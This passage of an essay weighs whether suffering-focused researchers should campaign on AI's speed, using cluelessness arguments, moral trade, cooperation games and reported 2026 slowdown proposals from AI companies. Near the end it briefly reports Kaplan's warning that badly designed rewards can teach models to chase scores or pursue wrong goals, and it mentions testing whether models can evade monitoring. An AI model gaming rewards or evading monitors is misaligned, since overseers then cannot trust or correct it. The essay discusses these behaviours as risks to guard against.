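| A future under benevolent humans has a value of 2.0, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work makes a rogue AI less likely, or more likely | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The probability taken from rogue AI all goes to benevolent humans, or mostly to "everything else" | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the first row, the work makes a rogue AI two percentage points less likely. That makes things worse overall if a future shaped by a rogue AI has a value of 0.7 and one shaped by benevolent humans only 0.2. In the second, the work might fail at its own aim, for example because AI companies become complacent. In the third, it achieves its aim but has side effects that outweigh the benefit.

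DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers are made up. The sign can flip if the reasonable ranges are this wide, but the estimates give no evidence that the ranges should be this wide, and a wide enough range for any effect will include both positive and negative values. The estimates also use typical longtermist values rather than suffering-focused ones, though DiGiovanni thinks the conclusion holds for any view that gives weight to everyone affected, however distant. Suffering-focused researchers clearly face at least the first problem, since they disagree about whether human control would reduce suffering.

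### Near deadlines and fewer side effects

One reply is that people only need to foresee their influence until the world enters what DiGiovanni's earlier guide calls a persistent state, a condition that then lasts for a very long time. They would not need to predict the next million years. An AI that could fix its own goals and prevent humans from interfering might create such a state, and this may be just years away. The reply depends on some persistent states being much more prone to vast suffering than others.

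A shorter forecast is easier, but someone still has to work out which states are worse and how to avoid them, as DiGiovanni acknowledged in the guide. The AI control model was about lock-in of this kind, and the sign still flipped. The reply also gives no reason to favour targeted work over a speed campaign, because supporters of a pause want to influence the same lock-in and can make the same defence.

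Targeted work affects fewer variables than a pause, so its range of possible effects should be narrower. But a narrow range can still cross zero, and a range of −0.01 to +0.005 leaves the choice as open as a range of −1 to +1.45.

The decision depends on how large the side effects are compared with the intended effect. Suppose the invented project prevents 0.3 units through its intended effect. If its side effects lie between −0.2 and +0.2, the total is between −0.5 and −0.1, and the project beats doing nothing. If they could be as bad as +0.5, the total could reach +0.2, which is worse than doing nothing. A researcher therefore has to show that the side effects would add less than 0.3 units.

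That may be possible for work on a well-understood flaw in a system that is about to be released. It is much harder for research meant to influence how superintelligent AI systems will bargain with each other. So the doubt is stronger for some targeted work than for other targeted work, and it is among the strongest for some of the work that suffering-focused researchers care about most.

### Building capacity for later

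Another response is to leave the hardest decisions to people who will know more, and to prepare them to make those decisions. Some of the broad work in DiGiovanni's guide is meant to do this. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Baumann calls this kind of capacity building the most important thing to do now. It includes getting more people interested in the problem and improving their understanding of it.

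Capacity building is most useful when the decisive lock-in is neither very near nor very far off. If it is only a few years away, future researchers will have little time to use what they inherit. If it is many decades away, they will have plenty of time, but the route to lock-in is harder to predict. Slower AI would give capacity building longer to work.

DiGiovanni objects that the rule may give a researcher no reason to think for another year, even if doing so would lead to an action that beats doing nothing on every assignment. That action might still not beat whatever the researcher would have done without the extra thought. DiGiovanni accepts that some other principle might justify the thinking. But if a rule can't recommend learning more before a very important decision, that is some evidence that the rule is too strict.

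### Whether reducing suffering is hopelessly difficult

The Future of Life Institute interviewer also asks Baumann whether there is too much suffering for anyone to do anything about, with animals on farms and in the wild, perhaps alien civilisations, and, if the universe is infinite, possibly infinite suffering. Baumann understands the feeling but doesn't think it is a strong argument. Sparing a thousand individuals from suffering matters just as much when there are a trillion others whom nobody can help. People who find the worst cases too depressing to think about can work on better politics or better values instead.

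The interviewer also asks a harder question, whether anyone can know what helps. Baumann agrees that the long-term future is difficult to influence, because it is hard to predict and because later generations can undo what people do now. But the difficulty is a matter of degree, and Baumann thinks something would probably help. If there are a million or a billion times as many individuals in the future as today, even a small chance of helping them could be worth more than reliable help in the present.

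That is a good answer to the worry that an action will probably achieve nothing, but not to the worry that it might do harm, because higher stakes multiply the harm as well. For example, if the estimated effect of an action ranges from −0.5 to +0.2, multiplying it by a billion still leaves the sign unknown.

Baumann's more relevant reply is that not every action is as likely to do harm as good in the long run. Enlightenment philosophers who wrote about democracy and the rule of law, and early advocates for animals, could reasonably expect their ideas to do good, and they were right. These examples support Baumann's point, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because the reformers were dealing with human societies they knew fairly well, and because people today are more likely to remember the ideas that succeeded.

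Practice on smaller problems might not help much either. The interviewer suggests starting with short-term work, where people soon find out whether they are succeeding. Baumann doubts that this feedback is the right kind. A campaigner for an animal welfare law finds out whether the law passes, but not whether it reduces suffering centuries later, and the same is true of someone lobbying for a pause in AI development.

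### Keeping or giving up best guesses

In a later essay also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) reduces the argument to three premises. First, to prefer an action for its overall consequences, people need a reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to weigh every possible outcome, would judge it better on average. Second, if their understanding of the outcomes is vague enough, they have no such reason on balance. Third, their understanding is that vague for every pair of actions once they count all the effects on everyone.

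Some critics reject the idea that one action can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. They argue that someone who accepts this idea can be exploited. Suppose someone has no preference between delaying AI and not delaying it, and agrees to swap a plan to delay for a plan not to. Somebody then offers to swap that for a plan to delay that is slightly worse than the first. If the person accepts both swaps, they end up with a worse plan than the one they started with. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people must ignore the options they have already given up. Someone who remembers the original plan can refuse the second swap.

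Other critics say that a best guess only has to be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has direct evidence that guesses about effects on such a scale meet that standard, and that a weak intuition is only one piece of evidence to weigh against known biases and explicit models. People can trust their judgement in ordinary life because they understand how things work and have a record of success, but when thinking about the long-term future, they have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

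That difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it is unclear where to draw the line. DiGiovanni asks whether a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Careful people could apply that test to the same project and reach different answers, especially if its main effects are only a few years away. The premise that our understanding is too vague to compare *any* two actions is therefore the hardest of the three to accept.

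What someone should do next depends on which premise they reject. According to DiGiovanni, people who set aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably work on near-term problems, perhaps by helping animals alive now. Those who think cautious steps, such as saving money, avoid the problem should take those steps. People who return to best guesses should include as many considerations as they can, however strange. They can then defend targeted work without proving that it could never backfire. But they will also have a best guess about the speed of AI, so if they still don't campaign on it, they need a reason other than the unknown sign, such as cost or cooperation.

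## Moral trade and cooperation between value systems

Someone who is quite sure that slower AI would mean less suffering might still decide not to campaign for it, out of consideration for people who want AI sooner. Suffering-focused writers give several arguments for this restraint, only some of which depend on getting something back from the other side.

### Trade between moral views

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different values in which each side judges the outcome better by its own values. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much farm animals suffer. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities that fight global poverty, and doesn't think animals matter morally. Without changing each other's moral views, they agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income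 to the poor. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for poor people is well worth a slightly less convenient diet, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price.

Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca and her colleague Christopher are each about to donate $1,000 to influence the same bill, she to a gun-rights charity and he to a gun-control charity. Since the two donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

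The deal can work even if each of them thinks their own side spends money better. Suppose Rebecca believes her campaign is twice as effective as Christopher's. She then expects the two donations together to help gun rights as much as an unopposed $500 would. The deal sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

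Some people have traded votes in this way. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let a supporter of a minor candidate in a swing state swap votes with a supporter of a major candidate in a safe state. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to cancel Republican and Democratic donations against each other and send the money to charity. It went offline before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved questions about campaign finance law.

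### Two lobbies that cancel out

DiGiovanni applies similar reasoning to space. Suppose people who want to prevent s-risks lobby governments against space exploration, while people who hope for a great civilisation across the galaxy lobby for it. To the extent that the two efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted their money. They would do better to agree to pursue their goals in ways that do less harm to each other's.

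Some invented numbers show why they might not. Each group can either lobby or do targeted work. Targeted work gains a group 4 units and doesn't affect the other group. An unopposed lobbying campaign gains the group that runs it 6 and lowers the other group's result by 8. Two opposing campaigns cancel out, leaving both groups with 0. In the table, the suffering reducers' result comes first.

| | Space advocates do targeted work | Space advocates lobby |
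| --- | --- | --- |
| **Suffering reducers do targeted work** | 4, 4 | −4, 6 |
| **Suffering reducers lobby** | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

Each group does better by lobbying, whatever the other does. If the other group refrains, lobbying brings 6 instead of 4, and if the other group lobbies, lobbying brings 0 instead of −4. But when both lobby, each gets 0 instead of the 4 it would get if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

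Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis can lead groups with different values to make choices that leave them all worse off. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik imagines two rival clubs at a university fair. An hour spent organising the fair brings each club 10 new members, while an hour on a club's own stall brings 15 members to that club alone. Each club counts a new member for its rival as half a loss. Organising is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5 to a club and working on its own stall is worth 15, so both clubs work on their stalls, for a net value of 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 each. If both had helped to organise, each would have gained 20 members, for a net value of 20 − 10 = 10.

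Tomasik suggests a compromise over space settlement. People focused on suffering would accept other people's ambitions to settle space, provided the settlers worked harder to reduce the suffering involved and concentrated on making settlement more humane instead of more likely. In a similar bargain over AI, suffering-focused people would leave the pace of development to others, who would in return adopt some precautions against the worst outcomes, such as testing models for sadism.

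However, the dilemma arises only if both sides are strong enough to affect the outcome. Suppose a group as small as the suffering-focused organisations would gain only 0.1 units from its own campaign. Lobbying would then leave the group with 0.1 if the other side refrains and −7.9 if the other side lobbies, while targeted work would leave it with 4 and −4 in the same two cases. Targeted work is better in both, so the group gives up nothing by staying out, and its own goals explain the choice without a theory of cooperation. Cooperation becomes a separate reason to stay out only if the group could have real influence, for example by winning over a very large donor or a government at a crucial moment.

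### Repeated dealings and reputation

In a single round of the dilemma, a group does better by lobbying. But if the same groups will meet again, a group that lobbies now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose each group refrains until the other lobbies, and from then on always lobbies. A group that breaks the truce gets 6 once and nothing afterwards, while a group that keeps it gets 4 in every round. A group therefore does better by keeping the truce if, after each round, the chance of another is more than one in three.

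Tomasik notes that repeated games tend to produce cooperation especially when they go on for a long time with no definite end. Most political disputes easily meet that condition, but the dispute over AI's speed might not. If the first very powerful AI systems settle who controls the future, the dispute could end, perhaps soon. People who expect this have the least reason to cooperate for the sake of future dealings, though they also think the most is at stake.

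Other people watch how a movement handles disputes, so its reputation can outlast any single one. Vinding (2020) argues in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that people are more willing to join a friendly movement than a hostile one, partly because membership reflects on them. This matters a lot to a field that has trouble finding staff. Vinding also argues that hatred, polarisation and the desire for revenge are among the main risk factors for deliberately caused s-risks. Altruists who needlessly provoke others could make the beings they care about a target. From a suffering-focused view, a bitter fight over AI could therefore do harm whoever won.

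These arguments are stronger against a nasty campaign than against campaigning at all. A polite campaign for slower AI development would please many people, and staying silent may disappoint them. Probably no position on how fast AI should be developed is good for a group's reputation with everyone.

Many of these benefits depend on other people noticing the cooperation, but Tomasik advises against cooperating in public while lobbying in private. One slip could ruin a group's reputation, and people often reveal their real intentions without realising it. Tomasik thinks it is safer to become someone who really does want to help other value systems.

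### Obstacles to a deal

An actual trade over AI's speed would require much more than courtesy, because each side would need assurance that the other was keeping its promises. Victoria and Paul trust each other enough that a yearly check is sufficient. Strangers could show each other receipts, or put money in escrow and lose it if they broke the agreement. But nobody can sign a contract on behalf of everyone who wants AI sooner, and a company that promised precautions against s-risks could quietly drop them when they became expensive.

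Ord points out that moral trade poses a particular problem for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. Under most forms of consequentialism, they should break their side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. Some suffering-focused people are consequentialists, so a potential partner could reasonably ask for guarantees.

The parties also need to agree on what would have happened without the trade. Paul has to believe that Victoria wouldn't have given the money anyway, and no contract can establish that. The suffering-focused organisations have never campaigned to change the speed of AI development, so people who want faster AI could fairly object to paying them not to start. Their objection would be stronger because several of the researchers say they don't know whether such a campaign would help.

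A group could make its offer more credible by starting a campaign and then offering to stop, but that would reward people for causing trouble. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat so that a vegetarian will pay him to quit. It would also be an odd tactic for researchers who are trying to make AI systems less vulnerable to threats.

Small groups also can't demand much. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals for power may both do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting for everything. Vinding imagines a compromise in which each side achieves 80% of its aims. This is better than a winner-takes-all fight for any side with less than an 80% chance of winning, but a side with a 99% chance has no reason to accept it.

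The weaker side can still get a good deal if the stronger side can grant what it wants with little sacrifice. Suppose certain precautions would mean AI developers give up 0.5% of what they want, while suffering reducers get half of what they want. The developers would end up with 99.5% instead of an expected 99%, and the suffering reducers with 50% instead of 1%. Vinding's point that most people would prevent intense suffering if they had to sacrifice almost nothing makes such cases plausible. In practice, though, developers may see no real risk of losing to such a small group. They would then adopt the precautions out of mild goodwill, if at all, and the suffering reducers would do better to ask than to bargain.

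Finally, the other side may not know that anyone is offering a trade. An engineer who has never heard of s-risks won't feel grateful that suffering-focused researchers haven't lobbied against her employer. Tomasik accepts that favours often go unrewarded, especially when the recipients assume the helper shares their cause. Restraint is even harder to notice than help. Suffering-focused groups could make the trade explicit by announcing what they are refraining from and what they would like in return, but their main essays on AI's speed don't do this.

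Even a successful deal might harm people outside it. Ord thinks such harm would seldom outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part in moral trade. But a private deal between suffering reducers and AI developers would exclude almost everyone whose life AI might change, including people who fear that rushed AI development will kill them.

### Weighing other people's values without a deal

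Gloor's rule in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* is to weigh an action's effects on values that many people or potential allies hold. The rule avoids most of these obstacles because nobody has to negotiate. Gloor doesn't say how large the weight should be, but the lobbying example gives a rough idea. Suppose the space advocates refrain from lobbying. If the suffering reducers then lobby instead of doing targeted work, they gain 2 units and the space advocates lose 8. The suffering reducers should therefore refrain if they give the space advocates' values more than a quarter of the weight they give their own.

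The rule is less clear about AI's speed because it covers everyone with a stake, including people who oppose a slowdown because they hope AI will cure them and people who favour one because they fear extinction. AI safety researchers' wishes matter more than their numbers alone would justify, since they are potential allies. If the values that favour slower AI turned out to be more widespread, the rule would strengthen the case for campaigning for a slowdown. The rule can't support staying neutral until someone has estimated what other people want and how much they care.

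Restricting the rule to prominent values also makes it partly strategic. If everyone adopted it, small groups with few allies, such as suffering-focused researchers, would get little consideration from the rest. Tomasik's version is strategic in the same way, since it recommends being nicer to more powerful value systems.

Gloor also offers a less strategic reason. On this view, morality includes both care for others and duties to other people that resemble the terms of a social contract. A person's care could focus entirely on suffering, but their duties would still require them to respect other people's life goals. This is close to contractualism, the view that people should follow rules that others could reasonably accept.

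Contractualism may not forbid campaigning to speed up or slow down AI development. People with very different goals could probably all accept a rule that lets everyone argue openly for the laws they want, since they would want that freedom themselves. They would be unlikely to accept a rule that allowed deception or sabotage. Contractualism is therefore a much stronger objection to secretly disrupting an AI company than to marching for a pause. It is also an awkward basis for suffering-focused ethics, because future digital minds can't negotiate with anyone. Ord makes Paul a contractualist partly to explain why Paul thinks animals don't matter.

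Moral uncertainty is another reason to refrain without a deal. Tomasik observes that you would have held other people's values if you had been born with their genes and raised in their circumstances, and that you may come to share those values later. What others believe is also some evidence of what you would believe if you were wiser. In the lobbying example, someone who gives the space advocates' values more than a 20% chance of being right should refrain if the advocates do.

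That figure assumes that a unit of value means the same on both moral views, but philosophers disagree about how to compare value across views. Someone acting on moral uncertainty also gives weight to plausible values, while someone following Gloor's rule gives weight to popular ones, so they can end up accommodating different people. Tomasik treats moral uncertainty as an additional consideration and thinks the case for cooperation is strong enough without it.

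### Evidential cooperation

One unusual argument for restraint is that your own choice can be evidence about what other people will choose. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to choose C or D without talking to one another. Anyone who chooses C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, and anyone who chooses D adds $5 to their own. Each person gets $38 if everyone chooses C and $5 if everyone chooses D.

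A player gets $5 more by choosing D than by choosing C, whatever the others do. But if the players all think about such problems in a similar way, a player who chooses C has reason to expect that many of the others will too. If choosing C raises the probability that each of the other 19 chooses C by 14 percentage points, the expected gain is 19 × 0.14 × $2 = $5.32, which is more than the $5 from choosing D. Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality", and later writers call its large-scale version evidential cooperation.

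Many decision theorists reject it, because they think people should consider only what their actions cause, and one player's choice doesn't cause anyone else's. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers took this causal view of Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, and about 20% took the opposite view. Oesterheld finds the arguments against the causal view much more convincing. When Hofstadter tried a game like this on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 of them chose D.

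The argument works only if the two opposing lobbies think very much alike. Suppose a group believes there is a fixed chance that its opponent will make the same choice. With the payoffs in the table, refraining has the better expected result only if that chance is above about 71%. People who want to prevent suffering and people who want AI as soon as possible are unlikely to be that similar in how they make decisions.

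They also know too much about each other for this reasoning to work. Oesterheld imagines a player who is about to mail a letter choosing C (cooperate) when a postal worker, who is almost never wrong about these games, mentions that 18 of the other 19 players will choose D (defect). The player's own choice is now almost no new evidence about what the others will do, so the reason to choose C disappears. Anyone who follows the news about AI is in a similar position, because the lobbying on both sides is already public.

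Oesterheld agrees that the conditions for this kind of cooperation are rarely met on Earth, and applies the argument to the universe as a whole. If the universe is vast or infinite, it probably contains a great many agents who reason about these problems as we do but have different values. Even a weak connection with each could matter. If your cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, the expected number who cooperate rises by 10 million. Some of them may be able to prevent a lot of suffering where they live while giving up little themselves.

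Your restraint can be evidence that others in a similar position will be considerate towards your values, even if they aren't the agents you benefit. The argument therefore avoids some obstacles to ordinary trade, such as the lack of contracts, but it also changes whose values count. A suffering reducer would avoid working against space settlement because cooperative agents elsewhere may want flourishing civilisations. The wishes of local lobbyists would matter mainly as evidence of what those agents value.

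The argument requires several controversial assumptions about physics and decision theory, and some knowledge of what distant agents want. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* calls the subject speculative and gives reasons to think that future actors will be better able to act on it, partly because they will know more about which values exist elsewhere. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the topic, it isn't currently one of the organisation's research priorities. It would be strange to give up an otherwise promising campaign mainly because of this argument.

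### When the other side never reciprocates

Tomasik advises helping other value systems, but not once they prove uncooperative. Tomasik thinks Barack Obama, for example, kept making concessions to Republicans in Congress and got nothing in return. When the other side won't cooperate, the argument from repeated dealings no longer supports restraint, and may even favour a campaign if that would persuade that side to negotiate. Vinding also thinks people can be too accommodating, for example because they fear confrontation.

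Reputation still matters, because potential recruits and allies can see how a group treats its opponents. Avoiding needless hostility also remains sensible if conflict makes the worst outcomes more likely. Neither consideration rules out a firm but civil campaign.

Gloor's weighting rule and moral uncertainty can justify refraining even without reciprocity, but the thresholds are higher. If the space advocates lobby anyway, the suffering reducers lose 4 units by refraining, and the space advocates gain 6. The suffering reducers should then refrain only if they give their opponents' values more than two-thirds of the weight of their own, up from a quarter. For someone acting on moral uncertainty, the necessary probability that the opponents' values are correct rises from 20% to 40%, and few committed suffering reducers would meet either threshold.

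Contractualist duties to other people don't disappear when those people behave badly, so they would still rule out deception and still permit an honest campaign. A lack of reciprocity affects the argument from evidential cooperation on a cosmic scale least, because that argument never relied on local opponents cooperating in return.

Being free to retaliate makes little practical difference to a group as small as the suffering-focused research community. In the earlier example, its campaign would still be worth only 0.1 units, and its targeted work 4. The community can stop doing favours for people who ignore its concerns without starting its own lobby.

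## Relations with the wider AI safety community

Suffering-focused researchers can't easily do without the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and company staff who try to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. That community is far larger than the two suffering-focused organisations, which together have about a dozen full-time staff. If suffering-focused researchers fought publicly with it over the speed of AI, they could lose money, colleagues and technical knowledge.

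### What the smaller group stands to lose

Until 2018, suffering-focused researchers seldom worked with the wider AI safety community, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran the institute that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The foundation thought its work on s-risks received less attention as a result. It shifted its effort from public moral advocacy to research, moved from Berlin to London partly to be near other researchers, and invited them to workshops. In May 2019, 21 people from institutions including DeepMind and OpenAI spent two and a half days near San Francisco discussing how to prevent very bad outcomes from AI. On average, they rated the event about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

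In the same year, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, gave the foundation $1 million over two years. The yearly amount of $500,000 was about half of what the foundation planned to spend in 2020.

The groups also share people, and in a field this small, disputes over AI policy would often be between former colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, once had a grant from the Effective Altruism Foundation's own fund, according to the foundation's yearly review, *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*. Jonas Vollmer, who worked at the foundation, later joined Kokotajlo's team. Vollmer was also a venture capitalist at a firm that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

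### Who can carry out the precautions

Gloor argues that alignment researchers may be better placed to reduce s-risks than s-risk researchers are. The first people to study s-risks chose the subject because the stakes seemed high, and they were not necessarily especially good at it. The most promising measures often involve the architecture and training of advanced AI systems, which alignment researchers know much more about.

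Gloor thinks people who shape the first very powerful AI systems could influence later events without foreseeing them in detail, because agents tend to keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change. Gloor's suggestions include training early systems not to model distant superintelligences, preventing malevolent traits, and keeping an AI's design far from any whose goals would produce something worse than extinction. Outsiders can propose such measures, but someone with access to the most advanced models has to test whether they work and persuade colleagues to spend time on them.

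Gloor doesn't assume that alignment research reduces suffering by itself, because it may also make near misses more likely. But AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruist stopped helping. Gloor also expects additional alignment work to affect s-risks, for better or worse, less than the best targeted precautions would. If so, a movement that pursues both could make alignment more likely and still reduce s-risks overall. This works only if somebody finds precautions with large and fairly predictable effects, which few of the current proposals have.

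Suffering-focused work also requires goodwill from people with other values. Gloor compares people who hope for a vast, flourishing future to parents who want many children and have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions so that none of them end up predictably miserable. Alignment researchers are more likely to listen to this argument if the person making it isn't also campaigning against them.

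### The danger of seeming hostile to humanity

Suffering-focused researchers have tried hard to avoid a reputation for secretly welcoming human extinction. People sometimes conclude that anyone who prioritizes preventing suffering must hold this view, because an empty planet contains no suffering.

Replying to a commenter who doubted that such varied moral views could support any shared conclusions, Gloor wrote that no value system's proponents should sabotage other people's efforts, and that there are better ways to pursue one's values. Even people who share the same values could be tempted to sabotage each other. Gloor imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. One is optimistic about the future, while the other has become pessimistic after reading some new arguments. If they can't settle the question by talking, the pessimist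 could apparently justify undermining the optimist's work, and the optimist could do the same in return, but Gloor thinks no good can come of this.

An open campaign for faster AI is not sabotage, but people who expect rushed AI development to kill everyone may see little difference, especially if the campaigners' moral views already make them suspicious.

The foundation turned such worries into written advice in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines describe three beliefs that are dangerous in combination: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that people should maximise expected value as they see it, whatever anyone else thinks, and that they should take their ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them. Someone who holds all three might try to obstruct efforts to prevent extinction.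 Vollmer and colleagues expect that any such attempt would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Other suffering-focused people would also lose donors, recruits and access to alignment work as a result.

Under the guidelines, writers should consider whether a reader could come away wanting to cause human extinction or to disrupt efforts to prevent it. They should also present opposing arguments fairly, promote compromise, and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Although the advice isn't about the speed of AI, a suffering-focused campaign for faster AI would fit it badly, because many people see slowing AI as a way to prevent extinction. A civil campaign for slower AI would be much easier to reconcile with it.

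Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote matching advice for the larger community in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). He asks writers to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering, and to point out when an argument assumes that creating many happy people is very valuable. He also asks them to discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms when their audience is receptive. Several leading organisations endorsed the guidelines, as did Bostrom and Ord. The paired guidelines are the closest the two groups have come to an explicit moral trade.

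A commenter under *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020* argued that the trade was uneven. Nearly everyone already considers astronomical suffering bad, so the larger community gives up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers have to cite arguments against their own moral views. The foundation replied that both documents recommend mentioning moral uncertainty, and that balanced writing would persuade more people. The commenter partly accepted this. Beckstead's request that writers state their contested assumptions makes the exchange more even, but the two sides were still in unequal positions because the suffering-focused side was receiving a million dollars from the other side's funder.

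Simon Knutsson, who had worked at the Effective Altruism Foundation's research institute, was much more critical. He presented Open Philanthropy's grant and the two documents, neither of them public at first, as an important example of people suppressing ideas and debates behind the scenes. The foundation admitted that it should have published its guidelines sooner and sought feedback more systematically. It also expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave the grant as an example. Both documents, however, include an instruction to put honesty or truth first if it conflicts with cooperation.

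Guidelines by Vollmer and colleagues may partly explain why suffering-focused researchers have published so little about the speed of AI development. They recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without discussing how the future could be bad overall, and suggest sharing riskier material privately. But anyone who asks whether a delay would reduce suffering has to compare how bad different futures would be. Some researchers may therefore have shared their views on a pause only with colleagues.

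### What the wider community wants in 2026

Good relations with the AI safety community used to be a reason not to campaign for slower AI. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, and that there seemed to be almost a taboo on the subject. One reason Grace collected for not trying was that agitating for slower progress would be "defecting" against friends who developed AI and whose goodwill helped get safety taken seriously at their companies. Tomasik had advised against lobbying to slow AI developers down for much the same reason. Grace disagreed, and thought people's first guess about whether to try slowing AI down should be a strong "probably".

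In 2026, several prominent people at AI companies and safety organisations asked for a slowdown themselves. The verified US–Chinese slowdown that Axios described in July comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the plan's four principles:

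- Governments prohibit sudden jumps in capability driven by AI systems that do AI research.
- Developers publish the research done in the most advanced training centres, including their training methods.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal collapses, computing power added under it gets destroyed, for example by kill switches that the rival country controls.

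The leading companies have also moved toward slowing development. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, though smaller-scale research continued.

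A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | AI progress in general, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 | The United States and China, each verifying the other |
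| OpenAI | How far AI may exceed human ability at each stage | AI companies, through shared standards |
| Anthropic | Training and use of very capable models without matching safeguards | Government agencies, under a federal law |

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures but objects that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants.

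IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* illustrates the objection with figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.902 (lower is better), but o3 scored 149 on a general capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit based on prediction alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. That should worry anyone who studies how malicious traits arise in training. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including auditors working inside the companies and tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

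The two companies disagree about what to measure and who should enforce the limits, but both accept that AI development needs some restraint. Neither proposes a halt, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, and OpenAI still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. These positions come from executives' statements and one detailed plan, so they are only weak evidence of what most safety researchers want.

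### From neutrality to quiet support

Opposing a slowdown would now hurt a suffering-focused group, because the group would be arguing publicly against the heads of two leading AI companies while asking their staff to adopt precautions against s-risks. Hardly anyone would gain except people who want faster AI for other reasons, and they have allies much richer than the group.

Staying silent about the pace of AI development is safer, but it may not be the most cooperative option. If most of the people whose help suffering-focused researchers need want a slowdown, supporting one is an easy favour to them.

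In the earlier example, a campaign that made a delay slightly more likely added at most 0.00145 units of suffering. Suppose a small group's support for a slowdown could do the same harm, but also earns goodwill that makes AI companies one percentage point more likely to adopt a precaution that would prevent 2 units. That goodwill prevents 0.02 units on average, about 14 times the worst-case harm. With these invented numbers, the group should support the slowdown even though it doesn't know whether a slowdown would reduce suffering.

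The result depends almost entirely on the goodwill. If a friendly statement raised the chance of the precaution by only 1 in 2,000, it would prevent 0.001 units, and the harm could be larger. An AI company may not notice that a dozen researchers agree with it, so the researchers would have to offer support that somebody values.

Suffering-focused researchers can probably contribute more through practical help than by adding a signature. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI. Suffering-focused researchers could endorse the wait and suggest using part of it to test the new model for sadism or a tendency to make reckless commitments. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their training methods, which would also help these researchers directly, because small outside groups currently know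 little about how companies train their best models. None of this requires a campaign or takes much time away from targeted work.

Suffering-focused researchers' support for a slowdown should be modest but not secret. Tomasik warns against cooperating in public while lobbying in private, so researchers should tell AI companies and governments the same thing. They also shouldn't overstate their confidence. Beckstead tells writers on the existential-risk side not to voice support for proposals they find unpromising, and the same standard would rule out telling politicians that a pause will prevent suffering when researchers have no idea whether it will. They can still honestly say that the effect on suffering is unclear, that many people have good reasons of their own to want a slowdown, and that certain safeguards would improve it.

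### Disagreement among the allies

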